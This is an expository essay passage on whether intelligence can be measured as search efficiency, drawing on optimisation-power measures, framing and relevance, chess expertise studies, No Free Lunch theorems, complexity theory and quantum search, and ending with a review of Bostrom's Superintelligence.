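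This removes the padding problem once everyone agrees on a default, but somebody still has to choose it. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that this choice was "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good default distribution would have to reflect the difference. But knowing how hard things are in each place is most of what the measure was meant to provide. Another reader worried that the better you understand an agent, the less its results surprise you, so that with complete knowledge nothing would count as an optimiser. A good reply is that the default describes what you would expect if no optimiser were present, no matter how much you know about the actual one.

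The same post also describes attempts to account for how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking leaves out. One version measures the value of every outcome from the worst one upwards, but then adding an imaginary disaster with no chance of happening changes the score. Another, based on work by John Wentworth, converts value directly into bits, but then multiplying all the values by ten gives the agent ten times as many bits without changing any of its choices.

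Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", their term for the random baseline. They ask how a random walk should explore a small brain circuit of 10,000 neurons and a million connections. It could vary the strengths of the connections, the neurons' firing rates or whole sequences of electrical pulses, and each choice would give a different K. They propose stating the choice openly and picking a baseline that underestimates the agent. Readers can then recalculate K themselves, as with the number of genes, but they still can't tell which baseline is right. The amoeba's K of 2 comes from distances and the flatworm's 21 from sets of genes, so the gap is not evidence that the worm is more intelligent.

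### Luck

A lottery winner who matched six numbers out of 49 hit one outcome in about 14 million. That counts as 23.7 bits, though picking the numbers took no skill.

Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence of an optimiser because the result would be surprising without one. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that it also matters how likely the result would be with one. If any real optimiser would have scored at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 times. By this reasoning, the lottery win is not evidence of skill, because a skilled player is no more likely to win than anyone else. The objection corrects what an observer concludes from the score, but the winner's score is still 23.7 bits.

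*Towards Measures of Optimisation* changes the score itself by averaging it over every possible outcome of an action. If the default is a randomly chosen lottery ticket, picking your own numbers gives you one chance in 14 million of scoring 23.7 bits, and otherwise you score 0. The average is less than two millionths of a bit. K doesn't need this correction because it already compares expected costs.

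Averaging removes luck if you know the odds or can repeat the trial many times. It's much harder to apply to a single event, such as one person's successful career. Yudkowsky added in *Optimization* that a mind may know the odds better than its observer does, and the observer will then underrate its plans. A sign of this would be plans that keep turning out better than the observer expected. The score also depends on the default. If the default is to buy no ticket, the default probability of winning is zero and a win scores infinitely many bits. The average is then infinite too, so by this measure anyone who buys a ticket has unlimited optimisation power.

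### Ten million ones and a song

A reader asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks. The first is to produce ten million identical binary digits. The second is to produce ten million binary digits that play as a good song when a computer reads them as an audio file. Only two strings solve the first task, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. If a million strings counted as good songs, writing one would score about 9,999,980 bits. The simpler task gets the higher score, even though a program of one or two lines can do it.

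Dividing by resources makes the problem worse, since printing identical digits takes much less effort than composing. K has the same problem, because a random walk would hardly ever complete either task and the digit printer takes less effort.

A reader of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post asking for a more rigorous definition, gave a mathematical version. Suppose one machine has to find the number that you add to a known number to get a required total, which takes a single subtraction. Another has to find the true and false values that make a long logical formula true, and no known method does this quickly for every formula. If each problem has one solution among 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, both machines score 100 bits.

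Yudkowsky replied that optimisation power is not supposed to match what people find impressive. The digit task looks easy because people see the short program at once. It would be the harder task for a searcher that tried strings blindly and learned only whether each one passed. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he made a similar point about Deep Blue. Its programmers solved their problem once, whereas the program has to find good moves in every game. He thought that to measure how impressive a result is, you have to consider how people shrink the search space and at what level they attack the problem.

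The digit printer should perhaps get credit only for the search that led to its program. This is close to Yampolskiy's view that intelligence lies in designing the algorithm. If a program 200 bits long prints the digits, a blind search has at most 2²⁰⁰ programs of that length to try, so the credit can't exceed 200 bits. The song keeps its high score unless somebody finds an equally short program that writes good songs. This puts the two tasks in the right order, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for a particular hit song, that song would be worth only a few bits. The score therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of the language rather than the set of options, but this does less damage because nobody would seriously propose a language like that.

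### Wealth and other people's work

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson pointed out that wealth and power also let people reach goals that would otherwise be very unlikely, and he didn't see how the measure would distinguish them from intelligence. For example, a billionaire can have a palace built on a mountain, and palaces are at least as rare as Corollas among the possible arrangements of atoms.

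Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with raw optimisation power in any one domain. Dividing optimisation power by resources roughly accounts for the money that the billionaire spends on the palace. It is much less clear how to account for what people got from others. One reader called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, since the buyer of a phone benefits from the intelligence of the engineers who designed it. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that two people with the same genes, one growing up around 1900 and one today, could achieve radically different things because of the knowledge and the economy around them. He thought he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but at best a wooden bicycle on a desert island.

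Building a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy and a history of science, not one clever person. Yudkowsky said this was partly why he spoke of "optimization processes" and not just of optimisers. That is reasonable and fits Turing's idea of cultural search, but it makes the score apply to a civilisation. Scoring one engineer would require dividing the credit between her and everyone she learned from, and the formula includes no rule for that.

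Chis-Ciure and Levin's K also leaves out the optimisation that came before the search. For the flatworm, it includes the 37 days of regrowth but not the long evolution that produced the ability to regenerate. Yudkowsky suggested that, instead of dividing by resources, one could count the optimisation that went into building the agent. This would deal with Hanson's worry in principle, but it would mean putting a number on evolution for a flatworm, and on evolution, upbringing and culture for a person.

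### One number for many abilities

Yudkowsky's full definition requires success across domains, which raises the problem of how much each domain should count. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no good answer. They are writing about AI systems, which can be superhuman at one task and surprisingly bad at a similar one, but their argument also covers people and animals. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An agent can do well with some of the great many possible goals and environments and badly with others. To get a single score, you have to sort the tasks into types and give each type a weight. One set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different result.

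Weighting tasks to favor human abilities doesn't solve the problem. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled reason to give language and puzzles more weight than such abilities. They grant that IQ scores may correlate with some wider set of abilities in humans, but a correlation within one species doesn't show that the same test measures the same thing in a machine or an octopus.

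The best-known attempt to avoid arbitrary weights comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They average an agent's success over all environments a computer program can generate, and give simpler programs more weight. But which programs are simple depends on the machine that runs them, which is the same difficulty as with the programming language for the song. Hibbard (2008) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine.

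Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest where abilities are only weakly correlated. If agents that did well at one task nearly always did well at the others, most plausible weightings would rank them in much the same order, and a single number would lose little. How strongly abilities correlate is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between people and machines. The objection doesn't affect K for a single task, because Chis-Ciure and Levin define K only relative to a particular problem space, but it does defeat their hope of placing amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on the same axis.

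If one agent does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, with no more resources, it ranks higher however much each task counts. This gives a partial ordering, in which some pairs of agents have no definite order. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he might have to be content with something like this. A chess program ranks above an earlier version that plays worse on the same computer, but neither program can be ranked against a person who loses to both at chess and can cook dinner.

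## The view that framing the problem and knowing things matter more than searching

Calculating optimisation power or search efficiency requires a set of options and a test for success. Critics of the search view think that choosing these is the larger part of most thinking. Many add that experts succeed mainly through what they know and search only a little.

### Problems that come without a search space

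Simon, one of the main defenders of the search view, supplied much of the material its critics use. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists the requirements for a *well-structured* problem. It needs a definite test for solutions and a problem space that can represent the start, the goal, every situation the solver might consider and everything the solver might learn on the way. If solving the problem means acting in the world, the space must also reflect the laws of nature accurately. All of this must be possible with a practicable amount of computation. A problem is *ill-structured* to the extent that it fails to meet these requirements.

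An architect designing an original house has hardly any of what a search needs: a test for success, a list of options and a way to predict results. The client has specified a number of rooms and a budget, but a house can meet both and still be bad. The possible materials include wood, marble, ice and camel hides, and any list the architect drew up could be missing something. Drawings and models don't fully predict how the finished building will perform either, and Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.

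Simon thought that even problems in formal logic and chess do not count as well structured. Someone looking for a proof may borrow an idea from the proof of a different theorem, and the original problem space may not include such analogies. In chess the best move is well defined in principle, but nobody can compute it, so players rely on a rough estimate and revise the problem each time the opponent does something unexpected. He concluded that people hardly ever encounter problems that are already well structured. They turn ill-structured problems into well-structured ones, and he agreed that this takes much of the effort.

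Simon denied that solving an ill-structured problem, such as designing a house, takes a different kind of process from solving a well-structured one. His architect works on one piece of the house at a time. When thinking about the heating, the architect recalls the available fuels, the coldest weather to expect and the heat that escapes through the walls. The architect then has definite options and a way to test them. The work therefore alternates between search in a small problem space and a memory process that recognises familiar features and changes the space. Simon described a design problem as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". He found the same pattern in a 1923 description of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. About fourteen departments each had a fairly definite task, and conferences settled the conflicts between them.

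Simon also argued against the view that all the difficulty of a problem lies in framing it. If that were true, only the first in a series of similar puzzles would be difficult, because the same framing would work for the rest. This refutes the extreme claim, but the argument applies only to problems that come in series, and an architect who wants to design an original house has fewer framings to reuse.

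The more serious gap in Simon's account is how memory recognises when a piece of information has become relevant. An architect's memory holds a great deal unrelated to heating. Simon proposed that features of the current situation trigger stored patterns, but he conceded that AI researchers had little experience with memories of the necessary size.

### Relevance and the frame problem

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking this point since his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He cited one of Newell and Simon's own records of people thinking aloud, in which a chess player notices that the opponent's rook is undefended and only then calculates moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculation "counting out", and he argued that chess programs only counted out.

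Dreyfus's general argument was that rules for picking out relevant facts lead to a regress. A machine given such rules must also determine which of them apply in its present situation. That depends on which features of the situation are relevant, so the machine needs further rules. Dreyfus thought that people escape the regress because they are always in a situation. They have bodies, needs and skills, and some things strike them as important before they apply any rule.

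Deep Blue later showed that in chess, checking moves one by one at high speed can make up for being much less able to pick out the promising ones. But the rules of chess fix the legal moves and define checkmate, and speed is much less help to someone who doesn't yet know what the options are.

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the *frame problem*. If a robot pushes a box across a room, the box changes its position but not its colour, and the door stays shut. A program that reasons in logic can't assume that the colour and the door stay the same. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, it may need nearly 100,000 separate statements that a particular action doesn't change a particular fact. Logicians later found ways to state, as a general rule, that things stay as they are unless an action changes them, so the technical problem is largely solved.

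Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of how a thinker can tell which of its beliefs an event affects without going through all of them. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. A third robot, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, sits outside the room ignoring thousands of irrelevant consequences one by one. Checking every item for relevance is itself a brute-force search, and it can easily take more work than it saves.

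Simon's 1973 paper describes a robot with a similar problem. Its internal picture of the world leaves out most details, including some that turn out to matter. Simon's remedy is to let the robot correct the picture whenever something unexpected happens. This is sensible when a mistake only means bumping into a chair, but Dennett's robot is destroyed by its first mistake, before it can correct anything.

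Jaeger, Riedl, Djedovic, Vervaeke and Walsh took the objection further in 2024. They call the ability to pick out what matters *relevance realisation*, and they distinguish small worlds, in which somebody has already defined the options and rules, from the large world that organisms live in. They argue that an algorithm always operates in a small world, so no algorithm can turn the large world into a small one. Organisms can because they have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things matter to them. In *Thinking and Reasoning Lecture 2*, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke described formulating a problem as the main way people avoid an explosion of possibilities.

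The argument works well against the idea that one fixed search space could contain everything an organism might do. It is less convincing as an argument that no algorithm could frame problems. People use a programming language's small, fixed set of instructions to describe things its designers never thought of. A program can also construct descriptions that were not in its input. Jaeger and his colleagues could reply that the programmer still supplies the purpose that a good description serves. But then the dispute is about where goals come from, and a machine might frame problems very well while pursuing goals that someone else gave it.

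### The mutilated chessboard

The standard example of a problem that depends on framing uses a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover those squares if each domino covers two adjacent ones.

Most people begin the mutilated chessboard puzzle by placing dominoes. An intact chessboard has 12,988,816 coverings, so a failed attempt on the mutilated board is not very discouraging when there seem to be millions of other arrangements to try. The psychologist Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who published experiments on the puzzle in 1990, reported that a computer program needed 758,148 placements to prove by exhaustive search that no covering exists.

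The colouring of the squares is enough to show that the covering is impossible. Each domino covers one white and one black square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The same argument works for a board with a hundred squares on each side, where an exhaustive search of placements would take far too long.

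Colour is also not part of the problem as stated, since the puzzle is just as impossible on a blank board. *Creative Solutions to Problems* (McCarthy, 1999) defines a creative solution, without any psychology, as one that involves concepts absent from both the statement of the problem and the general knowledge surrounding it. Its example is the mutilated board.

McCarthy had proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a hard test for programs that prove theorems. Logicians later showed that, in his formulation, the shortest proof by *resolution*, a standard method of automated reasoning, grows exponentially with the size of the board. Short proofs exist if the program may introduce new variables, which are in effect new concepts. This is very strong evidence for the critics, because it shows that no cleverer order of steps would have done as well as a new concept.

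Some representations fall between the two extremes. A program can work down the board row by row and record only which squares of the next row are already covered. Without using the squares' colours, it treats two partial coverings that leave the same squares open as one situation, because their differences don't affect how the rest of the board can be covered. With eight rows and at most 2⁸ patterns per row, it has to consider no more than 2,048 situations.

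### Is finding a new representation also a search?

Kaplan and Simon wanted to know why people find the puzzle so hard. One graduate student worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. Kaplan and Simon gave each group a different board, with squares that were blank, coloured, labelled with the names of two colours, or labelled alternately "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle fastest, and people with the blank board took longest and needed the most hints. The words seem to have helped because they made people think of the squares as pairs.

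Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a representation in much the same way as they search within one. Solvers first search through domino placements and, when that fails, search through ways to describe the problem. Successful solvers tended to look for what stayed the same across their failed attempts. For example, if you place 30 dominoes, the two squares left over always have the same colour. Noticing this in their failed attempts led solvers to the better representation.

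Gestalt psychologists had explained such cases differently since the early twentieth century. *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* describes a chimpanzee that couldn't reach some bananas until it saw the crates in its cage as building blocks for a staircase. In the Gestalt account, the solution comes when the animal sees the whole situation in a new way. According to *What makes an insight problem?*, theories like Newell and Simon's have generally failed to explain insight, though Kaplan and Simon's work is an exception.

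Their reply would be empty if it meant only that any new idea belongs to some set of possible ideas, because you can always name such a set after the solver has had the idea. This is the harmless reading of the search thesis, that any problem can be described as a search.

As a claim about how minds work, however, the reply can be tested. If it is right, people should try several representations and drop some of them, and what they see and know should affect which ones they try early. The bread-and-butter result fits this. So does a later study that *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* summarises, in which chess players solved the chessboard puzzle faster than other people and reported less surprise at the solution, but did no better on a puzzle about eight coins. A Gestalt psychologist could accept both results, though, since a cue or a familiar board may trigger the right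 view of the problem without any search. The thinking-aloud records are better evidence, because they show people considering descriptions that led nowhere.

The mutilated chessboard is unusual in that the right representation leaves nothing to search. In Katona's five-square problem, neither framing nor search seems to be enough alone. Sixteen matchsticks form five squares, and the solver has to move three sticks to leave four squares of the same size. Four separate squares use up all 16 sticks, so the solver needs to see that no two squares in the solution share a side. Even then, there are 560 ways to choose three sticks, and more ways to put them back. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports an experiment with 168 participants, in which some received a hint that narrowed the initial search and others received a hint about the representation. Either hint alone made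 little difference, but the two together significantly raised the success rate.

Kaplan and Simon's reply has content, but it weakens the case for intelligence as search. Nobody can list all the ways to describe a chessboard, so nobody can say how many bits it takes to hit on colour, or how long a random walk through descriptions would take. The reply also faces Dreyfus's regress, because a search among representations has to start from some idea of which kinds of description are worth trying. The regress can stop at things people notice without looking for them, such as a striking colour or a familiar pattern, but then some of what makes people intelligent is not search.

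### What chess masters know

Chess is well suited to testing whether knowledge replaces search, because everyone agrees on the search space. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), Adriaan de Groot reported experiments he ran between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student and international player. He showed people an unfamiliar position from a real tournament or match game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as if they were playing.

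On one position he could compare five grandmasters with five strong players well below that level. The grandmasters chose better moves, but they mentioned only slightly more moves in their analysis, about 35 against 31, and both groups looked ahead about seven half-moves at most. The difference seemed to lie in which moves they thought of. Newell and Simon's remark that grandmasters examine very few branches rests on this kind of evidence.

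De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. Masters could do this almost perfectly, and weaker players did much worse. Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 in the right place, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. So masters have a better memory for positions like those they have seen before, not a better memory in general.

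To find out what the master was remembering, Chase and Simon had the same three players copy a position that stayed in view. Players glanced at the original, placed a few pieces and glanced again. They usually placed the pieces from a single glance within two seconds of each other, and these pieces were often connected, for example because one defended the other. Chase and Simon used the same two-second limit to sort the pieces recalled in the memory test into groups, called *chunks*. The master recalled more chunks than the others did, and larger ones. Simon and a colleague later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. If each one brings a plausible move to mind, a master may have a good candidate before starting to calculate.

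Later researchers had to correct several parts of this account:

- Neil Charness found in 1981 that search depth does increase with skill among weaker players. De Groot had missed this because even his weaker group was quite strong, and with five people in each group he could have missed a moderate difference anyway.
- Fernand Gobet and Simon combined the results of many memory experiments in 1996 and found that masters do have a small advantage on random positions, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.
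- The original chunks were too small, partly because a player's hand can hold only a few pieces at a time. When players rebuilt positions on a computer, masters' chunks often contained a dozen pieces or more.

Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds raised a more basic objection in 1982. They showed chess players random positions, which stronger players remembered no better than weaker ones, and then asked the players to find a good move. The stronger players still found better moves. Familiar patterns can't easily explain this, so part of their skill must lie in how they analyse and evaluate positions.

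Time pressure limits search more than recognition, so it gives another way to separate their effects. Gobet and Simon studied exhibitions in which Kasparov played four to eight strong opponents at once, with far less time per move than usual. His results corresponded to a rating only about 100 points below his normal one, which they took as evidence that recognition accounts for most of a player's skill. But a player rated 100 points higher can expect to score about 64% against the weaker one, which is not a small advantage at this level. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later used a computer to check grandmaster games, and found about a third more serious mistakes in rapid games than in games at normal speed. Both results fit the view in *Modelling Recognition in Human Puzzle Solving* (2023) that people rely on both simulating moves and an overall sense of how good a position is.

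Knowledge can also make a search worse. An article in Scientific American describes experiments by Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and others, who gave master chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a famous one in five moves and an unfamiliar one in three. Players who had spotted the famous one generally failed to find the shorter one, though they were supposed to look for it. Their eye movements showed they kept looking at the squares in the familiar solution even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. They found the shorter mate when a small change to the position made the famous one impossible.

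This bias has limits. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* reports a test of 17 experts and 17 novices on positions that seemed to allow a familiar checkmate, although a defending piece prevented it. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. When it was merely worse than the best move, some experts chose it. A little calculation seems to protect experts from familiar moves that lose, but not always from ones that are good enough.

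On balance, the chess evidence supports the critics' claim that knowledge determines which options a person considers, and it shows that good players need far less search as a result. But the stronger players' success on random positions suggests that they still need some. Trained networks that choose moves without looking ahead are a separate test of how far knowledge alone can go. Much of what a master recognises comes from earlier games in which other players tried moves and found out whether they worked, as in Turing's cultural search. The search view therefore fits how a community acquires knowledge, but this leaves open how much one player searches at the board.

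### Agents that build the spaces they search

Chris Fields and Michael Levin proposed in 2022 that cognition in any system, from a cell to a robot, consists of navigating some space towards a goal. The critics' obvious reply is that somebody still has to provide the space. In response, Hartl, Pio-Lopez, Fields and Levin argue in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) that agents construct the spaces they navigate and keep revising them, and that this *remapping* is as important to intelligence as navigation.

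Hartl and his colleagues define remapping as the process by which a system works new information from experience into its internal representation of the problem. Their examples include the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new spatial maps when an animal enters an unfamiliar environment, and the visual cortex of blind people, which comes to represent sounds. Another example is language models, which turn pieces of text into points in a space where distances and directions reflect meaning, a representation called an *embedding*. They suggest that embedding a very large space in a smaller one can keep remapping under control, because it preserves some relations and discards the rest.

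The mutilated chessboard fits this idea well. You can replace every partial covering by two numbers, the count of white squares covered and the count of black squares covered. An empty board is the point (0, 0), and each domino, wherever you put it, moves you one step along the diagonal, to (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. A complete covering would be the point (32, 30) or (30, 32), depending on which corners are missing, and neither is on the diagonal. The map discards nearly everything about the arrangement of the dominoes but keeps the relation between the two counts, which is enough to show that no complete covering exists.

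But you could have compared countless other pairs of numbers, such as the number of horizontal dominoes and the number of dominoes that touch an edge, and most of them don't help. The definition of remapping covers good and bad choices equally, so it leaves Dreyfus's question about relevance open. It also covers both adding information to an existing space, as when someone learns that another arrangement of dominoes fails, and changing the space, as when someone starts to count colours. The critics had only the second kind of change in mind.

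The flatworm that regrows a barium-tolerant head shows why the difference between navigation and remapping matters. Hartl and colleagues first cite it as an example of navigation, since the worm's cells change their gene activity until they work normally again, and later as an example of remapping. To tell which it is, an experimenter would need to find out whether the cells already had a way to detect and respond to that kind of stress, or acquired a new one while the head was growing back.

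## The view that some problems are hard for any searcher

Some critics of the search view argue that if a problem is hard enough, no mind, however intelligent, can solve it efficiently. Yampolskiy concluded that a proof that certain well-known problems have no efficient solution would mean that intelligence has an upper limit.

This argument rests on mathematical proofs for searchers who can only test options, like the burglar at Simon's silent safe, but mostly on conjectures for searchers who can also study a full description of the problem.

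### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) compared search methods across every possible problem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. In their model, a problem is a table that assigns a score to each option, and a method is a rule for choosing the next untried option from the scores seen so far. They proved that any two methods perform equally well, averaged over all possible tables. This holds for every measure of performance that depends only on the scores the searcher has seen.

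Suppose three options, A, B and C, are each either good or bad. That makes eight possible tables of scores. Two searchers both try A first and find that it's good. One then tries B and the other tries C. Four tables are still possible, and B and C are each good in two of them, so neither searcher has an advantage. In larger spaces, too, every possible score for the next option occurs in equally many of the remaining tables, whatever scores a searcher has seen.

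So hill climbing, which moves to the neighbouring option with the highest score, is on average no better at finding high scores than hill descending, which moves to the lowest. Random search does equally well if you don't count repeated tries.

*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) discusses the objection that many of these tables would never arise as real problems. A space of 2²⁰ options, about a million, has 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible tables marking each option as good or bad. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can generate fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them, and nearly all the others look random.

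Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the average over all tables is a mathematical tool and not a claim about the world. How well a method does depends on how well it fits the problems people actually give it. But he adds that justifying a method takes more than saying that real problems are not a random sample of tables. You have to say how they differ from one in a way that favours your method. His example is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever prediction method does best on test data. Choosing the one that does worst would work just as well on average over all possible problems. According to Wolpert, nobody has formally stated the assumption that makes the usual practice better.

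Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the tie. When all problems in a set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the options of any problem in the set always produces a problem that is also in the set. They add that the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

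The silent safe meets the theorem's condition, because moving the one correct combination just gives another silent safe. Shuffling the clicking safe's combinations would destroy the relation between each combination and its neighbours, so that safe doesn't meet the condition. The theorem therefore rules out an advantage for intelligence only where there is no structure to exploit, as Newell and Simon had said less formally.

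### Problems whose answers are easy to check

Suppose a manager has to decide which of 100 employees will work on Sunday, following 1,000 rules such as "Ann, Ben or Carla must work" and "Dev and Eva can't both work". There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rosters, about 10³⁰, but a computer can check any one of them against the rules almost instantly. Computer scientists call this a *satisfiability* problem, which means finding out whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

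The manager can read the rules, and so can rule out many rosters without checking each one. If a roster fails because Ann, Ben and Carla are all off, the manager can reject every roster that leaves out all three, which is an eighth of the total. Even so, every known method that works for all sets of rules takes effort that grows exponentially with the number of employees in the worst case.

The class *P* contains the problems that some method can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. *NP* contains the problems for which some method can check a proposed solution that quickly. At a billion steps per second, a problem with 100 employees takes a thousandth of a second if the method needs n³ steps and about 40 trillion years if it needs 2ⁿ. With a method that needs 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only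 ten more employees in the same time.

Satisfiability is *NP-complete*, which means it belongs to NP and you can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it. Other NP-complete problems include whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given mileage, and whether a bag can hold items worth a given amount without exceeding a weight limit. An efficient method for any of these would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class. Most researchers believe they are different, but nobody has proved it.

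### One-way functions

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, but a cryptographer needs a problem that is hard nearly every time. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If someone applies it to a random input and shows you only the result, no efficient method has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that result.

The standard candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers. In Yampolskiy's example of information that isn't yet knowledge, the primes have 87 digits each. Multiplying them by the school method takes 87², or 7,569, single-digit multiplications. Recovering them from their product by trying one prime after another could take more than 10⁸⁴ divisions. Mathematicians factored this number in 2003 with a far better method, but that method also becomes impractical for much longer numbers.

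Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that P and NP are different, because reversing an easily computed function is a problem whose answers are easy to check. But as far as anyone knows, P and NP could differ without one-way functions existing, because the hard cases might be too rare for anyone to use. Real ciphers therefore depend on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

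How hard a problem is also depends on the machine. Peter Shor discovered in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, so multiplication would no longer be one-way for anyone with a large, reliable quantum computer.

### The square-root limit

A quantum computer helps much less with a search that has no structure. Lov Grover found in 1996 that it can search N options in about √N steps. For Simon's safe, his method starts with all 10²⁰ combinations at once, each with an *amplitude* of 1/√N. The square of a combination's amplitude is the probability that measuring the machine gives that combination. Each query flips the sign of the correct combination's amplitude, and a second operation then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. At first, each round of these two steps raises the correct combination's amplitude by about 2/√N. After about 0.79 × √N rounds, that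 amplitude is close to 1, so a measurement almost certainly gives the right combination.

Grover's method would need about 7.9 billion rounds to open the safe. At one round per second, that would take the burglar 250 years instead of 1.6 trillion. Listening for the clicks would still be much faster, at about eight minutes. Grover's method halves the search from 66.4 bits to about 33.2, so doubling the number of dials would restore the original difficulty.

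*Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better than about √N queries. The argument starts with a method that makes T queries on a safe that no combination opens. Those queries are spread over N combinations, so at least one combination receives a probability of at most T/N, summed over all the queries. Making that combination the correct one changes the method's final state by at most about 2T/√N. Unless T is comparable to √N, the method can hardly distinguish this safe from one that never opens.

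Real quantum computers may do worse. *The Complexity of NISQ* (2022) proves that noisy quantum computers without error correction lose the square-root advantage. They need at least about λN queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where λ is the noise rate. At a noise rate of one in a thousand, the safe would take around 10¹⁷ queries.

The square-root limit applies only if the searcher has to treat the problem as a sealed box, testing possible answers without using the problem's rules to narrow the search. Without that restriction, according to *Quantum Computation Beyond the Circuit Model* (2008), there are essentially no known techniques for proving that a problem needs at least a certain number of steps, on either a quantum or an ordinary computer. This helps explain why P versus NP is so difficult to settle. A proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out every sufficiently fast method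 a solver could find by studying the rules, not just every order of testing rosters.

### A perfect searcher that nobody can use

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a search method that is, in one sense, the best possible. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains how this method, called *universal search*, works. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks every answer they produce. A program l bits long gets 1/2ˡ of the computing time, so if it can solve the problem in t steps, including the check, universal search needs at most 2ˡ × t steps.

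The factor 2ˡ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. As problems get larger, the running time of universal search therefore grows no faster than that of the fastest possible program. But if that program is 1,000 bits long, about the length of a 125-character sentence, the factor is about 10³⁰¹.

Hutter's own method also covers problems whose answers are not quick to check. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and runs the fastest program it has found. For large enough problems, it usually takes about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. But it also adds a delay that doesn't depend on the size of the problem and grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Hutter concedes that his bounds on this delay are "tremendous".

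These methods show that the growth rate of an algorithm's running time may be a poor guide to whether it is practical. If P and NP are the same class, universal search, known since 1973, is already an efficient method, in the textbook sense, for finding a roster whenever one exists, but people might still be unable to use it.

Universal search spends nearly all its time on useless programs, so a searcher who knows which kinds of program tend to work can save time by trying those first. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version of universal search that reuses its earlier solutions. In one set of experiments, this sped up the search by a factor of 1,000, about as much as shortening the required program by ten bits would.

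### The monster in the library

The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt applied the argument to AI in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The monster in the library of Turing", 2015), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom had warned that machines much smarter than people could destroy humanity. Husfeldt imagines a library that contains every possible computer program. Most of the volumes are useless. One holds a program that prints "Hello, world!", and another holds Eliza, a simple conversation program from 1966.

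Husfeldt accepts, for the sake of argument, that a mind is a kind of computation, which would mean that some volume describes Einstein's brain. He also thinks that some volume describes something far more intelligent, the monster of the title, because it would be smug to suppose that evolution had already produced the best possible problem solver. He objects that this monster may exist without anyone ever finding it.

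The "Hello, world!" program has 23 characters. Even at 13 characters, with 128 symbols to choose from for each, there are 128¹³ possible programs, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷. A computer checking a billion per second since the Big Bang would have got through less than a fifth of them. Husfeldt granted that evolution found a path to the human brain, but said that nobody knows how to recognise such a path or follow it efficiently. He thought that machine learning, which was then replacing symbolic reasoning in AI, was an unlikely route. He also admitted that he might be wrong and was betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he couldn't define.

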